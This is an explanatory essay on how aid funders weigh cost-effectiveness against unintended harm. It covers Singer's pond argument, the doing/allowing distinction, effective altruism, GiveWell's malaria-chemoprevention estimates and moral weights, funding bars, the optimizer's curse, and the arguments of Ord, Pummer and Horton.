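# Cost-Effectiveness, Unintended Harm and Inaction in Decisions to Fund Aid

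## The question and the terms it needs

Foreign aid is the money, goods and services that governments, charities and individuals in richer countries provide to people in poorer ones. Funders have more proposals than their budgets will cover, and one common way to choose is to estimate how much good each proposal would do per dollar. The estimate is harder to act on when a programme that helps many people also hurts some. For example, a funder may have to decide whether to pay for a campaign that is expected to save thousands of children from a disease but may kill a few through rare reactions to the drug.

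That decision contains two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether funders ought to choose by net benefit at all, meaning the good a programme does minus the harm. The other is whether they may subtract the harm a programme causes from the good it does. Someone might reject net benefit as a guide because it steers money away from people who are expensive to reach, an objection about fairness that would stand even if no aid programme ever hurt anybody. Someone else might rank programmes by net benefit and still refuse to fund one that kills people, however high it ranks.

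### What aid is

Governments give most aid. The standard measure of their giving is official development assistance (ODA), which covers grants and the gift portion of cheap loans. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, compiles the figures. Its *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) put the year's total at $174.3 billion, or 0.26% of the donor countries' combined national income. The United Nations target is 0.7%, which four countries exceeded. Adjusted for inflation and exchange rates, the total fell by 23.1% in a year, the steepest drop on record. The United States, whose aid shrank by 56.9%, accounted for three-quarters of the drop. Final figures are due in December 2026 but will not reverse the fall. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) forecasts a further fall of 6.9% in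 2026, to $152 billion on a slightly different measure, the lowest level since 2014. It also forecasts that aid for malaria control will fall by up to 59.6% between 2024 and 2026.

Some of this money is emergency aid, also called humanitarian aid, which provides food, shelter and medicine to people caught in wars and disasters. It accounted for $15.5 billion of the 2025 total. Another $23.0 billion was spent on refugees in donor countries. Much of the rest is development aid, which pays for longer-term projects such as clinics, schools and roads.

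Private aid is smaller than official aid, but estimates of its size differ. According to the OECD's *Conclusions and way forward*, private philanthropy gave $68.2 billion in total for development from 2020 to 2023, close to 10% of official aid, and $52.8 billion of that crossed a border. The 2026 Global Philanthropy Tracker, as Giving Compass summarises it, puts philanthropic flows out of 47 countries at $82 billion in 2023 alone. The OECD's work concentrates on foundations, which may explain much of the gap.

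### Net benefit and the counterfactual

Net benefit is the expected good an aid programme does minus the expected harm, counting everyone the programme affects, not only the people it is meant to help. "Expected" here refers to expected value, which for any choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

Take an invented case. A funder can spend $11 million on a drug that will prevent 2,000 deaths. There is one chance in ten that a batch carries a contaminant, and if it does, 80 people will die who would otherwise have lived. The expected harm is a tenth of 80, or eight deaths, although no possible outcome has eight deaths in it: either the drug kills nobody or it kills 80 people. The net benefit is 1,992 lives. Dividing the money by that number gives the programme's cost-effectiveness, the net benefit per dollar, which works out at about $5,520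 for each life saved on balance. With a perfectly safe drug the figure would be $5,500. A one-in-ten risk of killing 80 people has added roughly $20 to the price of a life. (Deaths keep the example simple. A real estimate would also count illness, disability and lost income.)

The estimate also needs a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the donation. In their encyclopedia entry *Effective Altruism*, MacAskill and Pummer (2020) count only the effects of an activity that would not have happened without it. Suppose another donor would have paid for a quarter of the drug programme anyway. The funder's $11 million then accounts for three-quarters of the result, or 1,500 deaths prevented and six expected deaths caused. The net benefit is 1,494 lives, at about $7,360 each. The expected harm falls along with the benefit because deaths that would have happened without the grant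 do not count against it.

### Singer's argument and the pond

The best-known argument that people with money to spare should feel bound to fund aid comes from the philosopher Peter Singer. He wrote in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal, now Bangladesh, into refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million. Donors had given about £65 million, including £14.75 million from Britain, which had already spent more than £275 million on the supersonic airliner Concorde.

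From there, Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued in steps:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent such suffering by giving money to relief, and much of what they would give up, such as new clothes bought to look well dressed, matters very little.
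4. So they ought to give, and it is wrong of them not to.

The argument depends mainly on its second step, which Singer offered in two versions. The strong version, quoted above, would have people give until they reached what he called the level of marginal utility, the point at which giving more would cause as much suffering to themselves or their dependents as the gift would relieve. Under the moderate version, we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without giving up anything "morally significant". A family might then stop giving well before ruin, since its ruin would itself be significantly bad. Singer believed the strong version. He put forward the moderate one to show that even a principle hardly anyone would deny requires a great change in how people live, which he thought would slow the consumer society down and perhaps end it.

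Singer's example is a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in and pull the child out, because muddy clothes are insignificant beside the death of a child. The judgement is easy, but Singer argued that the principle behind it applies widely. Distance makes no difference, so a neighbour's child and a Bengali stranger ten thousand miles away have the same claim to help. Nor does it matter that others could help too, since the passer-by's duty is just as strong when other people are standing around the pond doing nothing.

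Suppose that £5 from everyone in similar circumstances would cover the refugees' needs. Singer argued that nobody would owe more than £5 if everyone gave that amount. Since not everyone does, it does not follow that £5 is the most anyone owes.

Singer concluded that giving to famine relief is a duty. Most people consider it charity and see nothing wrong with not giving. In a later postscript, Singer clarified that the argument covers development aid as well as famine relief. He still held the strong principle, but conceded that the moderate one is "too weak", because a reader who thinks fashionable clothes are morally significant can use it to escape the duty.

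In Singer's pond example, the rescue cannot hurt the child, the rescuer or any onlookers, and the rescuer loses only a set of clothes. The philosopher Leif Wenar later centred a reply on the absence of anyone the rescue could harm. That absence is a feature of the example, but Singer's principle also covers rescues that injure a bystander. He explained that "sacrificing" something comparably important includes causing something else comparably bad to happen, and also doing something wrong in itself. The principle therefore does not tell anyone to go ahead when the injury is as bad as the death it averts. Singer's explanation does not settle what to do when the injury is smaller than the good, or when one person is injured and a thousand benefit.

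### Consequences, constraints, doing and allowing

Moral theories disagree about this. Consequentialism is the view that only the value of outcomes decides what one ought to do. According to utilitarianism, its best-known form, an act is right if no available alternative would produce more well-being. A utilitarian thinks the 80 people the contaminated drug would kill matter exactly as much as any other 80, and that subtracting them from the 2,000 is the correct way to take them seriously.

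Other theories add constraints, which are moral limits on what one may do even when breaking them would make the total outcome better. MacAskill and Pummer give the examples of obligations not to harm, steal or lie. The constraint against doing harm is the one that bears on aid. A constraint may have a threshold, an amount of good at which breaking it becomes permissible, so that a person may not kill one to save five but perhaps may to save a million.

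A constraint against doing harm presupposes a difference between doing harm and allowing it. Doing harm means causing an injury oneself, while allowing harm means failing to prevent an injury that comes from elsewhere. Someone who holds a man's head under water kills him, whereas someone who leaves a man in deep water, knowing that he cannot swim, lets him die. Either man would have lived if the other person had acted differently, but the two cases seem different in kind. Consequentialists hold that the difference has no moral weight in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, almost all their opponents disagree.

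Whether someone intended a harm is a separate question from whether they did it or merely allowed it. The two are easy to confuse in aid, because the harms at issue are mostly side effects that nobody wanted. A driver who runs someone over without realising it has still killed her, and a person who watches a child drown in order to inherit his fortune has intentionally let him die. Certainty is also a separate question. A poisoner whose doses had a 20% chance of failing has still done harm if the victim dies. So the fact that a side effect is unintended, or only probable, does not show that the people behind the programme merely allowed it.

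The distinction between act and omission is closer still. An act is doing something, such as pressing a switch, and an omission is not doing it. Most killings are acts and most cases of letting die are omissions, so the two distinctions usually give the same answer. They seem to give different answers in a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Jonathan Bennett. A would-be benefactor has arranged a direct debit that would feed a starving child, but she rings her attorney and cancels it, and the child dies. Making the call is plainly an act. But she did nothing to bring about the child's hunger, so on a natural reading, which philosophers dispute, she allowed the death and did not cause it. A government that cancels a grant also acts, but that alone does not settle whether it has done harm or allowed it.

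### Effective altruism

The people most closely associated with funding by net benefit are effective altruists. According to *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019), seventeen people involved in founding the Centre for Effective Altruism chose the name "effective altruism" in December 2011. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities they believe are most cost-effective, credits Singer's essay with helping to inspire the modern movement for effective giving. Much of the movement's money for poor countries follows the research of GiveWell, a nonprofit that estimates what charities achieve per dollar. In a typical result, it finds that insecticide-treated bed nets save a child's life for about $5,500. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own online introduction, reports that more than 150,000 donors have used GiveWell's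 research to give over $2 billion to its recommended charities. That total is large for a private effort but equals only a little over 1% of one year's official aid.

Singer made a claim about what people ought to do, whereas MacAskill defines effective altruism as a pair of projects: using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with given resources, and using the findings to try to improve the world. "Good" means well-being, with everyone's counting equally, though he treats this as a working assumption that could change. The definition doesn't specify how much to give. It also doesn't commit anyone to utilitarianism, although 52.8% of respondents to a 2017 survey of the movement leaned towards it. Only 3.9% leaned towards deontology, the family of theories that puts duties and constraints at the centre. Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, likewise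 observes that deontologists can try to help others effectively within the limits of what they think permissible.

Those limits are part of the definition. MacAskill and Pummer first describe effective altruism as trying to find out how to do the most good and then trying to do it. Because doing this without exception might sometimes require harming people, stealing or lying, they add that it must be done "without violating constraints". The movement's introduction also rejects "ends justify the means" reasoning. Neither text lists the constraints or explains how far they extend, so it is unclear whether an effective altruist who pays for the drug, knowing of the one chance in ten, violates one.

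## How the cost-effectiveness of aid is calculated

The numbers for the invented drug programme were given. Real funders have to estimate them, usually by multiplying several other uncertain numbers. GiveWell publishes its calculations, so anyone can follow how one of its estimates gets from the cost of some tablets to the cost of saving a life.

### One estimate, line by line

In parts of Africa, most malaria occurs in a few months of the year. Seasonal malaria chemoprevention gives young children a course of antimalarial medicine in each of those months. The charity Malaria Consortium supports government campaigns in which trained distributors go door to door. GiveWell (2024) worked out what $3,000 would achieve in Nigeria, using figures from a $6.4 million grant it approved in 2023.

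| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly courses delivered | $3,000 ÷ $1.37 | 2,189 |
| Children protected for a season | 2,189 ÷ 4.4 courses each | 498 |
| Malaria deaths expected in a year without the medicine | GiveWell's estimate for these children and the older children around them | 4.1 |
| Deaths that would fall in the malaria season | 4.1 × 70% | 2.9 |
| Deaths prevented | 2.9 × 46% | 1.3 |
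| Deaths prevented after allowing for other funders | 1.3 less about a quarter | 1.0 |

A season's medicine costs about $6 a child, but saving a life costs $3,000, because most of the 498 children treated for that sum would have survived without it. Donors often confuse the two costs. *List of ways in which cost-effectiveness estimates can be misleading* (saulius, 2019) gives the example of Nothing But Nets, a charity that once told its blog readers that $100 would save ten lives. A net cost about $10, so the charity had in effect assumed that every net saves a life.

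Each line of the table has weaknesses. GiveWell calculates the $1.37 by dividing past campaign spending, excluding governments' in-kind contributions, by the number of courses children received. That number depends on surveys in which parents report whether their children had the medicine. GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium* (2024) reports that, based on these surveys, campaigns in Nigeria reached 78% of the children they targeted.

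The figure of 4.1 deaths is much harder to establish, because few of the places with the most malaria keep reliable records of causes of death. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) starts from the modelled estimates of the Global Burden of Disease project. It then adds 0.75 deaths from other causes for every death from malaria, because malaria control has often reduced deaths by more than malaria alone could explain. GiveWell describes the 0.75 as a highly uncertain guess, but these added deaths make up three-sevenths of the total in the table. If malaria caused no deaths indirectly, the same $3,000 would save about 0.57 lives, and saving one life would cost about $5,250.

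The 46% is an average over two groups. GiveWell expects 79% fewer malaria deaths during the months of treatment among children who take the medicine. The 4.1 deaths also include deaths among older children, who don't take it and benefit only because there is less malaria around them. The 79% is based on randomised trials, which together found 75% fewer malaria cases. A large observational study of real campaigns found a drop of only about 25% to 55%. GiveWell still trusts the trials more, though it says it doesn't know why the results differ.

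The last line of the calculation adjusts for the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without GiveWell's funding. Another malaria funder might have paid instead, and GiveWell puts the chance of that at 10% to 65%, depending on the place. It therefore lowers its estimates by 7% to 51%. The reduction is smaller than the probability because a funder that no longer needs to pay for malaria medicine spends the money on something else worthwhile.

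Costs have gone up since then. Giving What We Can's *Malaria Consortium* reports later GiveWell figures of $1.66 per monthly course, about $7 per child and about $5,000 per life saved. The higher price of a course alone would raise the Nigerian figure to only about $3,600, so the rest of the increase must come from other parts of the calculation or from an average that includes places where the medicine prevents fewer deaths.

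### Putting lives, health and income on one scale

Some programmes save lives, others treat a disability or raise incomes, so a funder choosing among them needs a common unit. Health economists often use healthy life-years. The disability-adjusted life-year, or DALY, adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with an illness or disability, weighting each year lived with the condition from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Funders can use DALYs to compare blindness with early death, but DALYs leave out income.

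GiveWell uses what it calls moral weights to compare gains in consumption, deaths prevented and disability prevented. GiveWell (2025) assigns a value of 1 to doubling one person's consumption (roughly, what they have to live on) for a year, and values other outcomes relative to that. Preventing the death of a five-year-old has a value of 134, compared with 84 for a newborn, 86 for a forty-year-old and 12 for someone over eighty. Preventing the loss of one healthy year to disability has a value of 2.3.

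In a simplified comparison, GiveWell values preventing the deaths of 100 one-year-olds at 12,700 units (127 each) and correcting clubfoot in 100 children at 2,725 units (100 cases × a severity of 0.237 × 50 years × 2.3). With these weights, clubfoot treatment is more cost-effective only if treating 100 children costs less than about a fifth of what it costs to prevent 100 deaths.

No experiment could show that these weights are correct. In early 2019 GiveWell based them on the values of its own staff, who gave a child's death 48 units and an adult's 85. It then paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey poor people about their values. IDinsight's *Measuring people’s preferences as a case study in shifting power* describes interviews with 1,820 people on low incomes in Ghana and Kenya. Some questions asked what people would pay to reduce a small risk of death, from which researchers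 infer the value of a statistical life. Someone who would pay $5 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying values a statistical life at $50,000. Other questions asked people to choose between saving lives in a community and giving that community cash.

The respondents valued preventing deaths more highly than GiveWell's staff had, and they put young children ahead of adults. GiveWell set its weights for preventing a child's death and an adult's death to 100, then used a survey of about 70 of its largest donors to vary them by age. A one-year-old's life now counts for more than two and a half times what GiveWell gave a child's life in early 2019, so a malaria programme with the same results would be rated that much better at saving children. GiveWell says that its approach is unsatisfactory and lacks a clear rationale. It also says that if it doubled the value it puts on consumption, some of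 the income-raising programmes it now rejects might qualify.

The final step is to compare each programme with a benchmark. For years GiveWell used the unconditional cash transfers that the charity GiveDirectly makes to poor households. A programme that did ten times as much good per dollar as these transfers scored "10x". GiveDirectly (2024) reported that GiveWell had raised its rating of the transfers three- to fourfold, after new evidence on local economies, consumption and child deaths. If GiveWell had kept the transfers as its benchmark, every other programme's score would have fallen to a third or a quarter of what it was.

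In November 2025, GiveWell separated its benchmark from GiveDirectly but kept the benchmark's old value. The benchmark is now the good done by doubling the consumption of a person who lives on $2.15 a day, adjusted for lower prices in poor countries. It comes to about 0.003 units of value per dollar, or about $330 per unit. GiveWell now rates GiveDirectly's programme at 3 to 4 times the benchmark.

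GiveWell's estimate for malaria medicine in Burkina Faso, made in December 2023 when a young child's life counted for 116 units, shows the whole chain:

1. A grant of $1 million, at $5.69 a child, protects about 176,000 children for a season.
2. Without the medicine 0.67% of them would die of malaria and associated causes in a year, 70% of those deaths would fall in the season, and the medicine prevents 79% of the deaths in the season. That makes about 650 deaths prevented, at about $1,500 each.
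3. At 116 units each, those deaths are worth about 75,500 units, or 0.0755 per dollar. GiveWell's less rounded figures make this 23 times the benchmark.
4. Child deaths make up 80% of the benefits. Higher earnings in later life add 16%, and fewer deaths among older people add 4%. Including them raises the score to about 29x.
5. GiveWell then adds 19% for other benefits and drawbacks, takes off 8% for concerns about the charity's information and management, and takes off 43% for the effect on other funders. A further adjustment of 0.3% makes almost no difference. The result is 18x.

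### Funding bars

A funding bar is the minimum cost-effectiveness a funder requires to make a grant. GiveWell sets its bar at a level where it expects to have enough money to fund every programme that meets it. When it expects more money, it lowers the bar and accepts programmes that do somewhat less good per dollar.

GiveWell's bar in 2025 was 8x. GiveWell (2026) reports that it approved $418 million in grants that year and that the average dollar did about 16 times as much good as the benchmark. The bar matters more than the average to a new donor, because GiveWell would have funded the 20x and 30x programmes anyway, so an extra donation tends to pay for something nearer 8x. In its *Metrics Report 2025* (2026), GiveWell gives a slightly higher total of $427 million, which includes donors' direct gifts to its recommended charities, and expects the year's grants to save about 86,000 lives.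 Dividing $427 million by 86,000 gives nearly $5,000 a life, which overstates the cost because GiveWell counted lives only for grants mainly meant to prevent deaths.

By May 2026 GiveWell had lowered its bar to 6x (GiveWell, 2026). For a programme whose only benefit was saving the lives of children aged one to four, this would raise the most GiveWell would pay per life saved from roughly $5,000 to roughly $7,000. *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) estimates that the lower bar may add around $90 million in grants during the year. At the start of 2026 GiveWell hoped to grant at least $500 million, and it now expects to grant more than $1 billion. *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs* (2026) sets a target of at least $2.5 billion in new malaria grants from 2027 to 2032.

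Most of the new money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose largest source of funds is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion and lowered its own cost-effectiveness bar for global health from about 2,000x to about 1,000x (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026).

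Those multiples use a different scale from GiveWell's. At 1,000x, each dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A health programme meets that bar if it buys a year of healthy life for $100, compared with $50 under the old bar. Coefficient Giving expects much more philanthropic money in the next few years. It expects other donors to then fund the cheapest ways of saving lives, so it would rather spend now, while a life costs less to save. It calls the increase in spending a one-off, and warns that the money it expects depends on volatile assets and may not arrive.

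It also wanted to bring the two organisations' funding bars together. If one funder rejects programmes that are more cost-effective than some the other accepts, moving money from the second funder to the first does more good for the same total spending. Coefficient Giving estimates that its 1,000x bar is about 4.5x on GiveWell's scale, still below GiveWell's bar of 6x.

The conversion is uncertain, however. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes how staff at each organisation rated a sample of the other's grants. Coefficient Giving's ratings of GiveWell's grants were only 11% higher than GiveWell's on average. But its staff were roughly three times as optimistic as GiveWell's about Coefficient Giving's own grants, many of which back research or policy changes. Coefficient Giving gave both views equal weight and used a conversion factor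 of 1.6. The gap between 4.5x and 6x is smaller than the disagreement about Coefficient Giving's grants, so it is weak evidence that the bars differ.

### Expected value and the optimizer's curse

All these figures are expected values, so for each input GiveWell aims for the average of the possible values, which may differ from the most likely one. A donor who gives $3,000 for malaria medicine may save nobody or three children. These chance differences average out over a $6.4 million grant, which GiveWell expects to save more than 2,000 lives. An error in the estimate of how many children die of malaria does not average out, because it affects every child in the calculation.

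GiveWell's staff give each input a range from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the values they think plausible, so they consider the true value as likely to be outside the range as inside it. For Burkina Faso, uncertainty about the death rate alone gives a result between 8x and 25x, and uncertainty about other funders gives one between 11x and 24x.

Choosing the highest of many uncertain estimates creates a further problem, the optimizer's curse. As saulius explains it, if someone weighs ten identical objects on inaccurate scales, the one that comes out heaviest is the one whose weight the scales overstated most. Suppose ten programmes are each worth 10x, and the errors in a funder's estimates have a standard deviation of 4. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 16x. A funder who chooses this way will on average achieve less than it expected, even if it has no bias towards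 any programme. It will also tend to favour programmes with poor evidence, because their estimates have the largest errors.

The standard remedy is to pull each estimate back towards what similar programmes usually achieve, and to pull harder when the evidence is weaker:

adjusted estimate = prior + w × (new estimate − prior)

where w = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

The prior is the funder's estimate before it saw the new evidence. Suppose the prior is 8x with a standard deviation of 4, and a study then implies 20x. If the study's error has a standard deviation of 2, the weight on the study, w, is 16 ÷ (16 + 4), or 0.8, and the adjusted estimate is 17.6x. If the error's standard deviation is 8, w falls to 0.2 and the adjusted estimate is 10.4x.

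GiveWell does something similar by judgement, without the formula. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* gives the example of deworming, or treating children for intestinal worms. A trial in Kenya found that it raised their incomes as adults by 10%. GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect, a rise of about 1.3%, because nobody has reproduced the result and the children's schooling had improved too little to explain so large a gain. It accepts the results of the malaria-medicine trials almost unchanged, because there were several good trials and they mostly agreed.

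Noah Haber, who won a prize in GiveWell's contest for critics, proposed running each model many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation), then ranking programmes by a cautious figure such as the 20th percentile of the results. GiveWell replied that it had already marked down the weak inputs, so ranking by a low percentile would mark them down twice and penalise programmes merely for being uncertain.

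If GiveWell's inputs are its considered beliefs, it is right to use their averages, as any funder trying to do the most good in expectation should. But some of its inputs were raw data. It adjusted the value of bed nets for mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide by averaging each country's test results, although the results in many countries ranged from 0% to 100%. The adjustment was 59% in Chad and 14% in neighbouring Nigeria, and GiveWell concluded that noise in the data may have led it to steer money away from Chad. It also attributed only 2% of children's deaths from diarrhoea in the Indian state of Bihar to rotavirus, against 36% in the Nigerian state of Bauchi. Its model therefore estimated that the rotavirus vaccine would prevent almost no such deaths in Bihar, although a trial in India had found that the vaccine cut severe gastroenteritis by 54%.

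GiveWell agreed to fix errors of this kind and to publish more ranges, but it kept ranking by its best guesses. Nobody observes the true effect of deworming on income, so GiveWell cannot show that cutting the trial result by 87% is closer to the truth than cutting it by 50% or 95%.

### How far outside critics would move the numbers

The Happier Lives Institute, a nonprofit that looks for the cheapest ways to make people happier, tried to reproduce GiveWell's estimates. In *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers*, McGuire, Plant and Dupret (2022) focused on the extra income that children are expected to earn later because bed nets protected them from malaria. This income made up 34% of the nets' total estimated benefit. The researchers were suspicious of the income estimate because, taken literally, it made nets four times as good as cash at raising incomes.

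The critics thought that GiveWell had relied on studies from places that were unlike those where its charities work and had more malaria. Correcting for the difference in malaria would lower the nets' estimated cost-effectiveness by about 17%. Adding studies that GiveWell had missed would lower it by 14%, and using more evidence on how the effects differ between men and women would lower it by 16%. These corrections overlap, and the critics estimated a combined reduction of 29%.

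They also had doubts about the other two programmes. GiveWell had relied on a single study of GiveDirectly's recipients, and wider data suggested that the recipients were 70% richer than GiveWell had assumed, which would lower the value of cash by 38%. They also found a second long-term study of deworming, from China. Averaging it in raised the estimate by 22%, and adjusting roughly for the differences between China and Kenya lowered it by 22%.

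A 29% cut would reduce a 16x grant to about 11x, still far above the bar, and an 8x grant to 5.7x, just under the current bar. Because cash was the benchmark at the time, the lower value for cash would also have raised every other score by about 60%, leaving nets slightly further ahead of cash than before. GiveWell later revised the value of cash upward instead.

Corrections on this scale seldom matter except for grants near the bar. A larger uncertainty is whether malaria medicine works as well in real campaigns as in trials. If cases fell by 25% to 55% instead of 75%, and every benefit shrank in proportion, the 18x estimate for Burkina Faso would drop to between 6x and 13x. The lower figure would only just clear GiveWell's current bar.

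The Happier Lives Institute also disagrees about which unit to use. Its *Estimating moral weights* (2020) proposes well-being-adjusted life-years, or WELLBYs, which are based on how satisfied people say they are with their lives. Measured in WELLBYs, relieving depression could be about as cost-effective as programmes that save lives. In 2023 GiveWell used WELLBYs to assess StrongMinds, a charity that provides therapy for depression, and still judged it less cost-effective than GiveWell's top recommendations. GiveWell accepts that switching fully to WELLBYs might produce different moral weights.

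### What the estimates leave out

GiveWell calls its figures "extremely rough" and says nobody should take them literally. It uses them to find large differences between programmes. When two estimates are close, it relies on other considerations, such as the organisation's track record, the opinions of experts it trusts, whether there is a convincing account of how the programme works, and whether the managers are likely to do a good job. Malaria Consortium did well on such criteria. National malaria programmes praised it, and it volunteered information about its own difficulties. When GiveWell asked people who make comparable decisions in finance and philanthropy, none said they would ever rely entirely on a quantitative model. They worried that a single bad assumption might mislead them.

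Ranges around a model's inputs don't account for benefits or harms left out of the model. GiveWell includes minor effects through a percentage adjustment. The 19% it added for Burkina Faso covers benefits such as medical bills that families avoid, and drawbacks including a 4% deduction for malaria parasites that resist the drugs. That deduction reflects current resistance but leaves out any future resistance that the campaigns themselves may cause. GiveWell's moral weights have so far left out benefits that are hard to measure, such as the greater control over her own life that a woman may gain from contraception, although GiveWell plans to look for ways to include them. The method therefore favours programmes with measurable results.

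The calculation also leaves out some considerations because its purpose is to estimate consequences. A year of healthy life counts the same whether it goes to someone who has been very ill for decades or to someone who has been well, although many people would put the sicker person first. As saulius notes, the estimate ignores the means, so a lobbying campaign that succeeds by bribery would score as well as one that succeeds honestly. The total doesn't depend on who or what caused a death. If a three-year-old died from a reaction to the malaria medicine, the natural entry in GiveWell's units would be minus 127, and saving any other child of that age would exactly cancel it.

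## The argument for funding what helps most, and objections from fairness

A funder could accept every figure in GiveWell's model for malaria medicine and still ask why those figures should decide where the money goes. The best-known answer comes from Toby Ord, the philosopher who founded Giving What We Can. In *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (2013), he argued that health programmes differ so much in what they achieve per dollar that a funder who ignores cost lets people die whom the same money could have saved.

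### How much programmes differ

Ord's main example is a budget of $40,000 for fighting blindness. In the United States, that sum trains one guide dog and its owner. In Africa, it pays for surgery for trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness. Ord put the cost at less than $20 per patient cured, so the same money would cure more than 2,000 people. If everyone matters equally, a funder who pays for the guide dog forgoes about 99.95% of the good the money could have done.

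The example overstates what the surgery does. The operation mostly prevents further damage by stopping the eyelashes from scraping the eye, and sight already lost to trachoma doesn't come back. Some of the 2,000 patients would never have gone blind. But even if only one in ten would have gone blind without surgery, the money would spare 200 people from blindness, compared with providing a guide dog to one blind person.

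Few budgets allow a choice between American and African patients, as Ord acknowledged, so he also compared five ways of spending money on HIV and AIDS. His figures came from the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (2006), a large collection of cost-effectiveness estimates. Surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer common in people with AIDS, did the least good per dollar. Drugs that suppress the virus did about 50 times as much. Preventing mothers from infecting their babies did five times as much as the drugs, condoms about twice as much as that, and education for high-risk groups such as sex workers about twice as much as condoms. Those rounded steps multiply to 1,000, and Ord's unrounded figures gave 1,400. (HIV drugs have since become far cheaper, so the gaps would look different today.)

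The collection covered 108 health interventions. For $1 million, the least cost-effective provided 20 years of healthy life, the median 5,000, and the most cost-effective 300,000, or 15,000 times as much as the least cost-effective. Ord knew these were rough estimates, but he pointed out that a 150-fold difference would remain even if the best intervention were ten times worse than it looked and the worst ten times better.

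Other moral considerations, he argued, are rarely that large. It may be unfair to treat a million people in a fairly affluent city when the same treatment could be shared with poorer villages nearby, but it isn't so unfair that it cancels 99% of the value. Because the budget is fixed, the funder is only comparing the lives it could save in one way with those it could save in another, not putting a price on life. Moving money from a programme that saves 1,000 people to one that saves 10,000 saves 9,000 more, which is nearly as good as finding a second budget of the same size for the better programme.

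Later scrutiny supports a large spread, but probably one far smaller than 15,000-fold. In 2011 GiveWell checked the same collection's estimate for deworming, about $3 per year of healthy life, and found errors that had made the treatment look roughly a hundred times too cheap. Correcting them moved deworming from near the top of such a list to below the median. Together, the errors were about ten times larger than the allowance Ord made for the best interventions.

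Random error also exaggerates the spread of any list of estimates, for the same reason that the highest estimate is usually too high. The best intervention on Ord's list looked 60 times as good as the median. If half of the variation in the list (measured in powers of ten) is error, the standard correction reduces this advantage to the square root of 60, or about eight times. GiveWell's current scores show a similar spread, from 3 or 4 for cash transfers to more than 20 for its best grants. GiveWell mainly scores programmes it already thinks promising, so the range across all aid must be wider. A careful funder can probably expect to do around ten times as much good as with a typical health programme. This is enough to support Ord's argument, because a funder who chooses the typical programme still gives up about nine-tenths of the possible benefit.

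### Reasons for people who are not consequentialists

Consequentialists will readily agree with Ord. He argued that others should agree too, because every plausible ethical theory gives outcomes some weight, especially when thousands of lives depend on a decision. People who also care about virtue or rights have no reason to disagree in his cases, since curing more patients violates nobody's rights.

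Chappell calls the attitude these theories can share beneficentrism, the view that "promoting the general welfare is deeply important" and belongs among a person's central projects. Utilitarians think morality consists only of promoting the general welfare, but a beneficentrist can also accept special duties to family and constraints against harming people, and can make time for projects that help nobody. Chappell adds that if giving goes beyond duty, a donor who chooses a good charity over a better one makes something like a practical mistake but still deserves praise for giving.

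A bolder claim is that choosing the less effective charity can be wrong even when keeping the money would have been fine. Pummer (2016), in *Whether and Where to Give*, estimated that about half of the three hundred or more people he had asked found the opposite view plausible, that someone who is free to keep her money is free to give it to any charity she likes. He argued against this view with a case in which one runaway train is heading towards a single stranger and another towards a hundred. A bystander can stop either train by putting an arm on the track and losing it, but he cannot reach both tracks in time.

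Losing an arm is a large enough sacrifice that the bystander may do nothing. But if he chooses to make that sacrifice, it seems wrong to save the one instead of the hundred, because saving the hundred would require no greater sacrifice. Pummer concluded that it is often wrong to give to a charity that does much less good than another, even when it would not be wrong to give nothing. He allowed an exception for causes close to the donor's heart. Someone devoted to fighting blindness makes a sacrifice when she gives elsewhere, so she may choose a blindness charity that does slightly less good.

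Neither argument covers programmes that cause harm. Ord discussed cases in which doing more good does not conflict with anyone's rights, and Pummer stipulated that none of the charities he considered caused harm. Someone who believes in a constraint against doing harm can therefore accept both arguments and still refuse to fund a programme that will kill people.

### Horton's all or nothing problem

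The philosopher Joe Horton noticed that this kind of reasoning leads somewhere odd. In his case, which McMahan (2018), in *Doing Good and Doing the Best*, quotes, a building is about to collapse on two children. A bystander can do nothing, save one child by letting the building crush his arms, or save both children at exactly the same cost. Two judgements seem right:

- The bystander may do nothing, because saving anyone would cost him his arms.
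- The bystander may not save only one child, because saving both would cost him nothing extra.

If doing nothing is permissible and saving only one child is wrong, it seems to follow that a bystander who isn't going to save both ought to save neither. Both children would then die because of a principle meant to save more children. Similarly, suppose a donor is permitted to keep her $6,000, but could give it to a charity that would save one child or to another that would save two. If giving to the weaker charity is wrong, a donor who cannot bring herself to support the stronger one apparently ought to keep the money.

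Under Horton's solution, a bystander who is unwilling to lose his arms may do nothing. If he is willing to lose them to save one child, he can't use his arms as an excuse for not saving both, so he ought to save both, or at least one if he won't save both. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, identifies two difficulties with this. Anyone who makes a sacrifice for others was willing to make it, so on Horton's account such sacrifices never go beyond duty. The account also favours the selfish, because if two people both keep their arms, only the one who was willing to lose them acts wrongly.

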